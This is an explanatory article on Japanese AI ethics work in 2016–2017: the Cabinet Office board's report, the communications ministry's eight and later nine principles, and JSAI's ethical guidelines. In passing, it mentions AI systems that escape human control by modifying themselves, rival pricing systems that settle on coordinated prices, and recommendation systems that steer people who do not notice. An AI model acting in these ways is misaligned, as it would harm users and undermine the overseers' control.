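# Japan's Cabinet Office board on AI and human society compared with other Japanese AI ethics efforts of 2016 and 2017

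## What was the Cabinet Office board, and what did it conclude?

In 2016 and 2017, three Japanese bodies worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society ("the board") met in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the government, and surveyed the questions that AI raises for society. An expert conference at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications ("the ministry"), which is responsible for telecommunications, drafted principles for AI developers that the ministry wanted other countries to discuss. The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence ("the society"), the academic association of the country's AI researchers, wrote a code for the society's members.

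| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | The ministry opens its Conference on Networking among AIs ("the 2016 conference"), which runs until June. |
| 29–30 April 2016 | At the G7 ICT ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, Japan distributes a one-page list of eight principles for AI research and development ("the Takamatsu proposal"). |
| 30 May 2016 | The board meets for the first time. |
| October 2016 | The ministry sets up a successor to the 2016 conference, the Conference toward AI Network Society ("the Conference"). |
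| 20 January 2017 | The board holds its sixth and last meeting. |
| 24 March 2017 | The board issues its report. |
| 28 July 2017 | The Conference issues its Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions ("the 2017 draft guidelines"), with nine principles. |

The society's code, the JSAI Ethical Guidelines, also came out in 2017. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, Iino (2024), an economy ministry official, gives a chronology of Japanese AI guidance that begins with the ministry's document of July 2017. The chronology omits the board's report, perhaps because the board wrote no guidelines.

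### Where the board came from

The board grew out of the government's science plan for 2016 to 2020, which the Cabinet adopted on 22 January 2016. The plan centred on Society 5.0, the society meant to follow those of hunting, farming, industry and information. *懇談会設置の背景*, the Cabinet Office's slides on the board's origins, defines it as a human-centred society that joins digital and physical space. In such a society, goods and services fit people's needs whatever their region, age, sex or language, and the economy grows while social problems are solved. The government regarded AI as the key to Society 5.0 and had already decided it wanted the technology, so the board's task was to help it along.

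The same plan has a passage on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of technology, a term that comes from human genome research. The government named AI, along with genetic testing and regenerative medicine, as a field where society increasingly has to make ethical and legal decisions. It committed to creating formal or informal settings where people with different interests could talk. It also considered it desirable for the state and academic societies to write ethical guidelines where the research needed them.

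The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office body that steers science policy, was responsible for the follow-up. The prime minister chairs the Council, which has seven cabinet members, including the prime minister, and eight executive members, according to Harayama's talk to a British-Japanese meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2016). On 24 May 2016 the Cabinet adopted its yearly science strategy and assigned the Council to work out what AI required on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), and the board met six days later.

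The board was formally under the minister of state for science and technology policy, who by its fourth meeting was Yosuke Tsuruho. Its mandate was to examine how AI and human society affect each other, so that AI research and use could develop soundly. Yuko Harayama, an executive member of the Council, chaired it. At the fourth meeting she said that people tend to see such discussions as a brake, but that technology policy needs steering. The board used the same metaphor in the conclusion of its report.

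### Members, meetings and the public

Harayama had eleven colleagues on the board. Three were lawyers: the labour law specialist Shinya Ouchi; Fumio Shimpo, who took charge of the legal issues; and the practising attorney Izumi Hayashi. Noriyuki Yanagawa and Masazumi Wakatabe were economists, and Shoko Suzuki came from education. The technical members were Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics, the deep-learning researcher Yutaka Matsuo, the systems engineer Kazuo Hashimoto, and Toru Nishikawa, head of the AI company Preferred Networks. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo studied the relation between technology and society. The panel was broad, but it had only one company head and nobody from a trade union or consumer group.

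Eight government offices sent observers: the Cabinet's IT strategy office, the intellectual property headquarters, and the ministries for communications, education, health, agriculture, the economy and transport.

The board first met on 30 May 2016, then on 5 July, 28 July (in closed session), 6 September, 18 October and 20 January 2017. Five days before the October meeting, some members also spent three hours in small groups with outside experts and students, looking for issues the board had missed. Most of the issues they raised were ones the board had already identified.

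The board also asked the public for its views. A web questionnaire, open from 7 to 31 July 2016, received 110 responses. From 26 November, Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, ran short workshops two or three times a week. Visitors imagined life in ten years with self-driving cars, an AI novelist, AI in medicine or an AI conversation partner, and wrote down their hopes and fears. By the last meeting, the museum had held 33 sessions with 150 people and gathered 270 opinions, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第６回）議事録* (2017). The opinions were split about evenly between hopes and worries.

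The museum's staff told the board that these opinions largely matched the board's own discussions. This is weak confirmation, because the staff had built the scenarios from the board's four fields and from interviews with its members and other experts. Some opinions did not match. One visitor thought it would be sad to go home to see one's parents and be met at the station by a self-driving car instead of them. Another feared that novels written to each reader's taste would leave people with nothing in common to talk about.

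### The table

The board's members were proudest of their method. Matsuo argued that discussion of AI and society easily becomes ungrounded because anybody can comment on it, and that a systematic procedure gave the board's work its value.

The members first chose four fields close to daily life or to Japan's industrial strengths: mobility, manufacturing, personal services (including medicine and finance) and conversation. For each field, the secretariat described a plausible near future and collected the problems it might raise, often as small scenes. In one, from the Cabinet Office's *事例の検討*, a person in their sixties is riding through town in a self-driving car when a boy runs out from behind a utility pole, and the problem is whom the car should protect.

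This collection soon grew too large to compare, so the secretariat cut it to nine typical cases. Three involved mobility (self-driving functions, ride-sharing and automated delivery), two manufacturing (the factory and the production of creative works), three personal services (medical diagnosis, credit screening and recommendation systems), and one conversation (the dialogue agent). The secretariat then compared the cases by asking questions about each from six viewpoints. Ethics, law and society came from ELSI. The board added the economy because of AI's effect on jobs, education because of the children who would live with the results, and research and development (R&D) because developers needed guidance.

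Reading across from field to field, the secretariat put frames of the same colour around questions that resembled each other, and wrote what they had in common in a last column. The row on liability, from the Cabinet Office's *共通する論点の抽出*, runs like this in shortened form:

| Viewpoint | Mobility | Manufacturing | Personal services | Conversation | Common issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Who is responsible for an accident during automated driving, at each level of automation? | If a power-assist suit misreads its wearer's muscle signals, does the wearer answer for the movement? | Who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis? | Who is responsible for losses after a dialogue agent or translation system misunderstands someone? | Divide responsibility clearly, arrange insurance for the rest, and weigh the risks of using AI against those of not using it. |

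A reader can also trace a general statement back to the cases behind it. Harayama wanted this, and Yanagawa and Arai also pressed for it because they expected journalists and legal scholars to cite only the concrete examples, if they cited anything.

The procedure's nine cases cannot cover a general-purpose technology. At the third meeting, members objected that nobody could extract "universal" issues from them, so the last column lists "common" issues instead. Shimpo also worried that a list of risks makes people overlook any risk that is not on it.

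### What the board found

Michiteru Kitazaki, a fellow in the secretariat, presented the draft report at the last meeting. Its main text was about 21,000 Japanese characters long, an hour or two of reading, and its appendices ran to more than 120 pages. The final version, the Cabinet Office's *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書* (2017), presents its findings under the same six headings.

On ethics, the board worried most about influence that people do not notice. A recommendation system may steer people who believe they are acting on their own wishes, and a lender's system may rank them without their knowledge. The board also considered whether a dialogue agent that passes for human should always have to disclose that it is a machine. The Cabinet Office's *懇談会での議論の抜粋*, a collection of members' remarks, includes a question about how far a business in AI romance may go, with the example of men who fell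 in love with the chatbot Xiaoice. Matsuo and Hashimoto pointed out that advertising already manipulates people, so the board did not treat manipulation as unique to AI. It concluded more broadly that people must balance human judgment against the machine's, and that both the right balance and ethical attitudes will shift as the technology improves.

The legal findings were more detailed, and the members argued about them more. They agreed that unclear liability holds companies back. Shimpo observed that no Japanese law forbade self-driving cars as such, yet domestic firms hesitated to run them while foreign firms were already doing so. The members also agreed that not using AI can be a risk in itself. Arai had raised this at the fourth meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第４回）* (2016). She described a very rare case of leukaemia at the University of Tokyo's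 hospital, where a doctor had found the diagnosis in a list of candidates ranked by an AI system. A hospital that declines such a check and misses the disease may one day have to explain its decision.

The board had more difficulty with insurance. Arai asked the members to suppose that self-driving cars save a thousand lives but that one of them kills a child, in a way any human driver would find absurd. Unlike a patient who takes a new drug, a pedestrian has not accepted the risk, and she did not think existing law provided for this. Shimpo replied that criminal liability might need separate thought, but that risk and insurance could deal with civil liability, as they do for other accidents. Hayashi traced that solution back to the early days of marine insurance. In January the members were still asking whether "insurance" meant the driver's policy, the manufacturer's or a compulsory public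 scheme, and Harayama sent the passage back to the secretariat. Arai seems to have had the stronger argument, because insurance only settles who pays, and she was asking whether society should accept the trade at all.

The board also looked for a way to reconcile the use of big data with privacy. It preferred to handle AI-assisted creative works through contracts and guidelines rather than new exclusive rights. It thought lawyers might eventually have to re-examine modern law's reliance on individual responsibility.

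On the economy, the board expected work to change rather than simply disappear, with people moving from routine tasks to more creative ones. It warned that if workers' abilities did not fit the new tasks, a country could have unemployment and a labour shortage at the same time. The board therefore wanted workers to learn how to change jobs, companies to make decisions faster, and the state to provide training and consider whether a safety net was necessary. Ouchi thought employers were far too relaxed about these changes.

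The board applied the same reasoning to education. It wanted researchers to establish what current AI could not do, and schools to build a curriculum on that evidence. In early 2017 its candidates for abilities AI lacked were deep understanding of meaning, imagination drawn from one's own experience, finding the problem that needs solving, and communication for joint work. The board called the matter urgent because schooling takes years and AI moves quickly. It did not say what should happen to a curriculum if AI gains some of these abilities while the children are still in school.

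The board's main social concern was an "AI divide" between people who can use AI and people who cannot. Its best example is ride-sharing, which should help old people in the countryside most. Those without a smartphone may be unable to book a ride and end up worse off than before as ordinary taxis become more expensive or disappear. The board also wanted nobody to be forced to use AI, and it mentioned possible addiction and conflict between people who use AI and people who refuse to.

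In its R&D findings, the board said developers should follow the ethical rules of their institutions and academic societies and work on security, privacy, human control and transparency. It relied on the eight principles the ministry had already published. Hashimoto doubted that transparency would satisfy anyone if it meant tracing a computer's inferences. He argued that a step-by-step account of probabilities is not yet an explanation in the social sense, and that social scientists would have to help determine what is. Harayama believed the draft covered this point and promised to check the wording.

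### Why only the near future?

At its first meeting, the board decided to deal with technology that already existed or would probably exist soon, because "AI" covered so many things that the members wanted a more definite subject. Harayama described this scope in slides for the British meeting as "not science fiction!" For the same reason, the report mostly uses the term "AI technology". Arai thought that artificial intelligence proper did not exist yet, only techniques that came from trying to build it.

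At the board's fifth meeting, Wakatabe brought up the *Terminator* films and said that such images cause real anxiety even if they look fanciful (Cabinet Office, *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第５回）議事録（案）*, 2016). Harayama responded with a separate box in the report, titled "Will AI surpass humans?" Drawing on expert opinion, the board wrote in it that superintelligence was very unlikely to emerge from an extension of existing techniques such as machine learning, and that there was no prospect of it for several decades. The board accepted that other groups might still reason from the worst case, however improbable, and thought both kinds of discussion could continue together. Those decades have not yet passed, but the forecast already looks overconfident. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (April 2026) describes systems that form their own plans toward a given goal, carry them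 out in many steps and check the results.

The focus on everyday uses also limited the board's discussion of military and malicious uses. Ema had asked from the beginning about dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, but Harayama conceded at the last meeting that the board had not managed to cover it. Matsuo added that cybersecurity specialists start by assuming an attacker, whereas the board's discussion was unclear because it had never settled whether its imagined users meant harm.

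### The dispute over recommendations

In October, Wakatabe had asked for the report to include a list of tasks for the government, like those at the end of social science papers. Harayama was doubtful because some ministries were further along in their own discussions than others. She offered instead to raise problems and suggest points for action.

At the last meeting, Wakatabe again argued that the report should contain some policy proposals on which the members agreed, even if they had gone further on some issues than on others. He mainly had in mind employment, with education and employment policies to address it, but thought the proposals should also cover competition, regulation and industrial policy. Ouchi likewise wanted a strong message that education and employment policy must work together.

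Shimpo, who had spoken earlier in the same meeting, saw the matter differently. He thought the board had been able to discuss such a wide range of topics because it was a *kondankai*, an informal discussion panel, rather than a committee or a strategy council. He wanted the report presented plainly as the start of a discussion, partly because critics would otherwise complain that this was all the board had managed. He also asked the government to continue the work after the fashion for AI had passed.

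Harayama agreed more with Shimpo. She said it was difficult to make concrete proposals to particular ministries at that stage, and she preferred to describe what policies should take into account, above all that several of them were linked. The Cabinet Office minutes record no vote, and the members left the final wording to her. Both positions had merit. A panel without the power to bind any ministry could lose goodwill by issuing instructions, but a report addressed to researchers, officials, companies, teachers and users together gives none of them much to act on.

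Wakatabe and Ouchi influenced the text. In the January table, the heading on national measures mentions economic and education policy; in the Cabinet Office report of 24 March, it also mentions employment policy. The education chapter now comes directly after the one on the economy instead of after the one on society, in line with Ouchi's criticism of the order. The report has no chapter of recommendations.

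## What did the ministry propose at Takamatsu, and what did it draft afterwards?

The board relied on the ministry's eight principles for its R&D findings. The ministry had taken up AI more than a year before the board first met. In early 2015 it convened twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives to discuss the future of information and communications technology (ICT). The group had no lawyers, according to the law professor Souichirou Kozuka in *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018). It reported in June 2015, and the much larger conference that took over in February 2016 included lawyers.

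The ministry became interested in AI because it was responsible for telecommunications networks. Kozuka explains that AI systems have more potential when they connect to each other, which they do over the networks the ministry oversees. In slides for the government's AI strategy council, ministry officials added that the networks in turn need AI to make their control more flexible and automate their operation. The ministry was also interested in AI's economic benefits. Shortly before the Takamatsu meeting, The Japan Times reported a government estimate that AI would bring Japan an economic return of about ¥121 trillion by 2045.

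### AI networking

The ministry called its subject AI networking, by which it meant that AI systems connect through the internet or other networks to one another and to other kinds of system. The 2016 conference expected this to happen in four stages, which the ministry's briefing of late 2016 sets out:

1. Each AI system assists people on its own, for example over the internet, without coordinating with other AI systems.
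2. AI systems form networks and adjust to one another automatically, as when service robots work with sensors or industrial machines with each other.
3. The networks extend human abilities, for instance through artificial limbs that a person moves by thought.
4. People and AI networks coexist.

The conference hoped this would lead to a "Wisdom Network Society", where people live in harmony with AI networks and use them to share knowledge and work together across distances. The conference defined intelligence as the function that turns existing data and knowledge into new knowledge, and wisdom as the human ability to apply that intelligence to problems. Kozuka considers the idea too abstract, and maybe too idealistic, to be a policy goal.

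Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired the 2016 conference, whose 37 members held five full meetings and thirteen in smaller groups. The board kept to the near future, but the conference projected the effects of AI networking on sixteen fields, including disaster prevention, farming and nursing care, from the 2020s to the 2040s. It also sorted the risks into two groups. In the first, a system fails to work as it should because of hacking, unforeseen interactions between AI systems, opacity or a loss of human control. In the second, a system harms people's rights and interests, for example through accidents, invasions of privacy or a bad influence on how citizens vote.

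### One page at Takamatsu

The conference published the eight principles in an interim report on 15 April 2016. Two weeks later the ministry presented them to the G7 ministers on a single page in English, titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. In one sentence above the principles, the ministry stated the need to begin discussing an international guideline for developing AI that would connect to networks. The models for this guideline were the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that often sets such standards.

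Each principle was a line or two long. The conference's final report of 20 June 2016 gave more detail on what they might involve, and the examples in the last column of this table come from the ministry's briefing.

| Principle | What the Takamatsu proposal asked for | Examples from June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can explain and verify how the system behaves. | Keep records of its operation; avoid "black box" algorithms. |
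| User assistance | The system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose. | Sensible default settings; designs that everyone can use. |
| Controllability | Humans can control the system. | An emergency stop; limits on what the system can do and reach. |
| Security | The system is robust and dependable. | Resistance to cyberattacks, sensor jamming and physical attack. |
| Safety | The system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and others. | Keep inherent hazards to the necessary minimum. |
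| Privacy | The system does not infringe the privacy of users and others. | Protect the home from intruding robots, as well as personal and brain data. |
| Ethics | Developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy. | Take care when connecting brains to AI. |
| Accountability | Developers answer to users and others affected. | Explain the system, disclose information and talk with those concerned. |

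Controllability had the longest list of examples. The conference wanted developers to assess the risk that a self-modifying AI system would stop behaving as intended. It also mentioned controlling an AI system's "motives" through its goals and its reward function, the score the system learns to increase.

The ministry's paper at the Takamatsu meeting only listed principles and called for discussion. Kozuka writes that Japan introduced the draft guidelines there, but the ministry did not have a draft until the following year.

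### What did the G7 agree to?

Sanae Takaichi, the minister of internal affairs and communications, asked the G7 countries to lead an international discussion on AI's effects and on principles for its development. She wanted the OECD and other international organisations to help, and industry and academia to take part. At the ministers' joint press conference (2016), she repeated the request and named the International Telecommunication Union as another partner.

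The ministry has always maintained that Takaichi won the other participating countries' agreement. Its briefing of late 2016 says so, as does *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides by a ministry official. Takaichi herself was a little more modest after the first day, saying she was "generally supported" in calling for further discussion, according to The Japan Times.

In their joint declaration, the G7 ministers (2016) listed AI with 5G and robotics among the emerging technologies whose development they wanted to encourage. They planned to take the wider social and economic implications into account in their policies. The declaration did not mention the eight principles or a guideline. At the press conference, the British, Italian, American and German delegates talked about internet access, data flows and standards. Neither they nor the EU's delegate brought up principles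 for AI, though the EU's delegate said he agreed with everything Takaichi had said.

These accounts are compatible if the other countries agreed only to keep talking, which was all Takaichi had asked of them. It would be wrong to conclude that the G7 adopted the eight principles. The best evidence from outside the ministry that the meeting mattered is an annex to the declaration the G7 ministers made in Turin in September 2017. In the annex, which Tsuchiya quotes, the ministers described later events on AI as building on "the debate initiated" at Takamatsu, and gave the work of the ministry's experts as an example.

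The Cabinet wrote the plan for internationally recognised principles into its IT strategy on 20 May 2016 and into its growth strategy on 2 June. The ministry repeated its appeal at an OECD ministerial meeting that month.

### The Conference and its two subcommittees

The Conference first met on 31 October 2016, again with Sudo as chair. It had 34 members and four advisers. The board had a single company head, while the Conference's members included the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, as well as a public policy director from Google. The companies that would have to follow the principles therefore helped write them, which made the principles more practical but also gave the companies a chance to weaken them.

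The Conference divided the work between two subcommittees. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who had been acting chair of the 2016 conference, led the subcommittee on R&D principles. Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo led the one on impact and risk assessment.

The second subcommittee was to imagine AI in use, list what could go wrong, and estimate when each risk would arise, how likely it was and how harmful it would be. In one example from the ministry's briefing, a self-driving car needs its driver to take over in an emergency, but the driver has let go of the wheel and cannot respond in time. The secretariat rated both the likelihood and the harm as medium, placed the risk in the first stage of AI networking, and suggested tests and training to maintain drivers' skills. It rated the hacking of robots through the cloud as more likely and more harmful, and placed it in the second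 stage.

By June 2017 the Conference had assessed ten areas of use, including disaster response, farming and bank lending, according to its summary of the draft report, *報告書2017（案）* (2017). Some of the problems it found were specific to networks. AI systems with conflicting goals might have to negotiate with each other, and the pricing systems of rival companies might settle on coordinated prices. A list of principles for a single developer does not easily cover these cases, because each system may be working as its developer intended.

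The members also had to decide how general the guidelines should be. The secretariat offered three options: one text for all sectors, a separate text for each sector, or a common text with sectoral ones beneath it. It worried that separate texts would contradict each other when AI systems worked together across sectors. At the first meeting, the economist Toshiya Jitsuzumi urged restraint, arguing that nobody could foresee everything and that later generations should be able to settle the details.

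### From eight principles to nine

The ministry invited public comments on the main questions until 31 January 2017, according to its report on the consultation, *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017). It then held an international forum in March. On 28 July the Conference released the 2017 draft guidelines as part of its yearly report, which the ministry announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

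The added principle was collaboration, under which developers should pay attention to whether their AI systems can connect and work with others. Hirano had asked for this at the Conference's first meeting, and the secretariat's paper of 13 December 2016 had a section on a provisionally named "principle of collaboration". In the Conference's June summary it comes first, with advice to share relevant information, follow international standards, open up interfaces and license essential patents fairly. Telecommunications regulators had long dealt with the same matters for telephone and data networks, and of the nine principles this one most clearly reflects the communications ministry's leading role.

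Tsuchiya's slides divide the nine principles by purpose. Collaboration is meant to promote the benefits of AI. Transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics are meant to reduce its risks. User assistance and accountability are meant to make users and others more willing to accept AI.

The eight older principles also changed, mostly becoming less demanding. At Takamatsu the ministry had proposed "ensuring" that humans could control AI systems, but in 2017 developers were to "pay attention to" controllability. They were also to "make efforts" towards accountability rather than accomplish it, as first proposed. Transparency narrowed from the behaviour of the whole system to its inputs, outputs and judgments. Safety broadened to protect property as well as life and body. Under ethics, the June summary added that developers should try to prevent unfair discrimination resulting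 from prejudice in the data a system learns from.

The Conference further qualified transparency by asking developers to provide it only within reason, given the technology and its use. It did not expect them to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, so outsiders would have to rely largely on the developer's own explanation. This was consistent with the 2016 G7 declaration, in which ministers opposed general rules that make access to source code a condition for selling mass-market software.

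### Why the draft was not binding

According to Tsuchiya, Takaichi had asked from the start for a framework without legal force. The Conference described its draft as soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct but are not legally binding. It wanted developers and others to share the guidelines and good practice internationally. It also wanted the rules to be neutral between technologies, to avoid an excessive burden on developers, and to be revised as AI changed. Participants from Japan, the United States and Europe at the March 2017 forum had also leaned towards this approach.

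Kozuka found no explicit reason in the draft for avoiding binding law, but he suggests several. AI was developing fast, and early regulation could have stifled it. Japan has rarely responded to a new technology with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. The Conference was also an informal body run by the ministry's policy research institute, and a proposal to change the law would have needed a more formal panel. Its informality did allow members to discuss cars and hospitals, which fall under other ministries.

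Kozuka points out that the drafters wanted developers to build safety, security and privacy into their designs but did not address enforcement or what should happen if a developer failed to do so. He also worries that the emphasis on explanation could suggest that once developers have explained how a system works, users bear the risk of whatever it does. This seems the more serious weakness, since few users can judge a technical explanation well enough to know what risk they are taking on.

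### Would principles discourage research?

Non-binding principles may still discourage research if developers expect critics, customers or courts to treat them as rules. Hirano discussed this objection in January 2017, while the Conference was still consulting the public. He acknowledged that engineers might distrust lawyers, and quoted an old saying that engineers make the pie bigger while lawyers only decide how to cut it.

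He answered that the public already feared that nobody could control, predict or understand AI, that it would cause mass unemployment, and that machines might surpass humans around 2045. He thought somebody had to persuade people to accept the technology, and that soft law could help.

The argument is a plausible prediction about public opinion, but Hirano offered no evidence that published principles make people more trusting. Nor does it show that the gain in trust would outweigh the burden on researchers. For this draft the direct burden was probably small, because the Conference had softened its demands so much. The effect in court was harder to predict. Kozuka notes that the draft called for developers to test controllability and safety in advance, and that a lawyer might see possible liability if a developer had neglected this. Yet he also suspects that the drafters meant to offer a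 "safe harbour", so that developers who followed the guidelines could at least show that they had acted in good faith. If he is right, soft law could have protected careful developers while increasing the legal risk for careless ones, which is a reasonable result.

Preferred Networks, the AI company whose head had sat on the board, made a different complaint in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), an opinion to a Cabinet Office council that was preparing its own principles. The company argued that "AI" can mean a field of research or intelligent information systems in general, and that people discussing such systems must specify which ones they mean, because the substance of the discussion depends on it. Artificial general intelligence, which the company did not yet consider technically feasible, was one of the cases it separated out. The ministry's draft is open to the same criticism because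 its nine principles applied to AI systems of every kind.

### The draft after July 2017

The OECD and the ministry held a conference on AI policy in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, where two members of the Conference presented the draft. Iino records that the OECD adopted its own recommendation on AI in May 2019.

The ministry put the subject before the G7, took its draft to the OECD and helped to organise the discussion there, but this does not establish that the OECD took any particular principle from the Japanese text. Resemblance would not establish it either, because many others were writing similar lists. In late 2016 the ministry itself compared its eight principles with recent statements from the White House, a British parliamentary committee and the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large American technology companies, and found much in common.

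In Japan, the ministry turned from developers to users because a developer cannot deal beforehand with every problem in an AI system that may keep changing as it learns in use. The Conference gave this reason in its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), and the ministry's guidelines for users followed in August 2019. According to *Conference toward AI Network Society's AI Utilization Guidelines*, a summary by the inclusion project We Count, they were voluntary and meant mainly for companies that offer AI services or use AI in their business.

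In April 2024 the ministries of communications and the economy merged the 2017 draft, which had been written for discussion abroad, with the user guidelines and a 2022 text from the economy ministry. The result was the AI Guidelines for Business, which are meant for companies in Japan. The two ministries' overview describes them as an update of all three texts.

The Conference still exists. On 1 November 2025 Sudo was its chair and Hirano its vice-chair, according to the ministry's list of members. It met online on 18 February and 7 March 2025, according to the ministry's minutes of the 29th and 30th meetings. The members held the 31st meeting by e-mail from 30 September to 3 October and approved the Conference's terms of reference, according to *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第31回）AIガバナンス検討会（第27回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Much of the work now takes place in smaller groups. One of them, which the Conference's governance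 panel shares with the economy ministry, is responsible for updating the section on AI risks in version 1.2 of the business guidelines, according to its terms of reference.

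## What did the AI society ask of its own researchers?

The society (JSAI) wrote its guidelines only for its own members, while the ministry wrote its draft for AI developers in any country. After a dispute over a drawing on the cover of its journal, the society set up the ethics committee that drafted the guidelines.

### The journal cover

For decades, the cover of the society's journal had shown dense text and diagrams. The society wanted something more appealing, so it held a competition, which drew about 100 ideas, and put the winner on the January 2014 issue. AFP's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) describes a young woman holding a broom, with a thick cable in her back. Ema says in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema* (2018) that the designer had imagined a vacuum cleaner in human form. Many people on social media saw a female servant,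 and the BBC reported the controversy abroad.

On 9 January the journal's chief editor and deputy editor apologised. They denied intending to discriminate, but admitted that the picture could be interpreted to mean that women should do the cleaning. They also regretted that a public academic body had not thought about this more carefully. In March the journal ran a special feature on the criticism, which included *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design* by two scholars of visual representation, Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014). It announced a new cover design the following year.

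Arisa Ema, who later joined the board, studied the affair with colleagues. Their paper *Ethics and Social Responsibility* (2015) treated it as evidence that AI researchers had too little contact with the social sciences and humanities. Ema also lobbied the society to set up an ethics committee, according to *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), an article in East Asian science studies. The society did so in 2014, and Ema was a member from 2015 to 2022, as Ema's CV records.

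By June 2016 the committee had nine members: six academics, a science fiction novelist, a business consultant and a science writer. Yutaka Matsuo, another member of the board, chaired it when the guidelines came out.

### Why the committee wrote rules for people

The committee had trouble agreeing on what AI ethics was, or even what AI was. It also worried that others would act first. In slides from June 2016, it warned that people outside the field might at any moment issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought, and that the subject could become a political or marketing tool. A code for researchers gave the committee something definite to present to the public.

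The members gave a further reason in a joint article for the society's journal that September, *人工知能と倫理* (2016). Most of the experts on the committee doubted that AI itself was a danger, because nobody knew how to build a system that could improve itself by rewriting itself. They conceded that experts had misjudged technologies before, but they thought the people who use and develop AI were a more realistic and immediate risk. One of their examples was the Dallas police, who had killed a suspect in July 2016 with a bomb carried by a robot. The robot was remote-controlled and perhaps not AI, but people had chosen its purpose, and a code of conduct could at least apply to people.

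### From draft code to guidelines

The committee presented a draft code of ten articles at the society's annual meeting on 6 June 2016 and posted it online the next day. By 30 June it had published replies to comments from the audience, according to JSAI's news list. It also took comments over the internet and revised the draft in December. It changed the text again after ethics specialists and the journal's editorial committee commented on the revision, according to a Korean translation of its statement. The society announced on 28 February 2017 that its directors had approved the code.

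Shun Tutiya, a panellist in June, supported a code. Tutiya argued in slides that AI researchers were not yet entitled to discuss the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they bore for their own results. In Tutiya's view, a code would be their Hippocratic oath and would show that they were not a cult. Tutiya also found overlaps among the ten articles and asked for a "meta-clause" committing researchers to follow the code and make others follow it. The committee did merge several articles. The final text has no clause about making other researchers follow the code, though it has one about machines.

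The table follows the Japanese text of 2017, which the directors approved before an English version appeared.

| Article | What members should do | What changed from the June 2016 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Serve peace, safety, welfare and the public interest; protect human rights and dignity; respect cultural diversity; try to remove threats to human safety. | Researchers "must" remove such threats in the draft. Dignity is new. |
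| 2. Laws and regulations | Respect research law, intellectual property and contracts; do no harm to others' information or property; never use AI with the intention of harming anyone, even indirectly. | The committee dropped a ban on unauthorised access to systems and data, and a call to repair unintended harm. |
| 3. Privacy | Respect privacy when using and developing AI; handle personal information as the law requires. | The committee dropped the rule that new uses of personal data need consent. |
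| 4. Fairness | Be fair; recognise that AI may cause inequality; take care not to discriminate when developing it; try to give everyone equal use of it. | The committee dropped a list of grounds of discrimination, including race, religion, sex and disability. |
| 5. Safety | Accept responsibility for the safety and control of AI; pay attention to confidentiality where necessary; try to inform and warn users. | New as a separate article. |
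| 6. Integrity | Behave in a way the public can trust; make no false or unclear claims; explain the limits and problems of one's AI honestly. | The explanation was an express duty in the draft. |
| 7. Social responsibility | Check the results of one's AI; warn the public of potential dangers; try to prevent misuse and to protect people who report it. | The committee dropped a duty to demand an explanation from anyone misusing AI. |
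| 8. Dialogue and self-improvement | Help the public understand AI; learn from the public; keep improving one's own abilities and support others who want to do the same. | The draft called on researchers to "enlighten" the public and correct its mistakes. |
| 9. Compliance by AI | (This article concerns AI itself.) | New. |

Most of the changes softened the text. The draft was for all AI researchers and developers, who would pledge to comply with it, while the final version covers only the society's members, who "endeavour" to act by it. The title also changed from a code to guidelines. The new wording on dialogue seems an improvement, since researchers who set out to enlighten people are unlikely to learn much from them.

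The guidelines kept the draft's duty to warn the public in full, and it is the most demanding duty left. Much of what Articles 2 and 3 require is already law, but a researcher who warns that a product may be dangerous could lose their job. The guidelines do not specify how serious a danger has to be, or what members should do if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, which Article 2 requires them to respect. The draft said that people who report misuse must not suffer for it, but the guidelines require members only to try to prevent this.

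JSAI's English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, may give foreign readers a stricter impression than the Japanese text. In it, members "shall undertake and comply with" the guidelines, and those who report misuse shall suffer no loss. The society published this version on 3 May 2017, more than two months after announcing the directors' approval. The Japanese text is the better guide to what members accepted.

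### Article 9: rules for the machine

Under the English version of Article 9, AI must follow the preceding articles "in the same manner as the members" of JSAI before it can become "a member or a quasi-member of society", meaning human society rather than JSAI itself. The Japanese wording differs slightly in requiring that AI be *able* to follow the guidelines, so the article reads more like a condition for membership than a rule that every AI must obey.

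The June 2016 draft had no article of this kind, though its privacy article hinted at one by calling on "systems containing AI", as well as researchers, to respect people's privacy.

Matsuo (2017) explained Article 9 in a statement for the committee. The guidelines were also to apply to what members made while following them, much like the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Matsuo thought that Japanese people who had grown up with the robot heroes of *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* could easily imagine AI as part of society, and noted that the European Union was discussing legal personhood for robots. The committee wanted people to ask what it means to be a member of society, and what it would mean for an AI to comply with ethical guidelines. According to JSAI's report of an open discussion on 24 May 2017, Matsuo added that the technology did not exist yet, but that high-level AI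 should follow the guidelines once researchers had created it.

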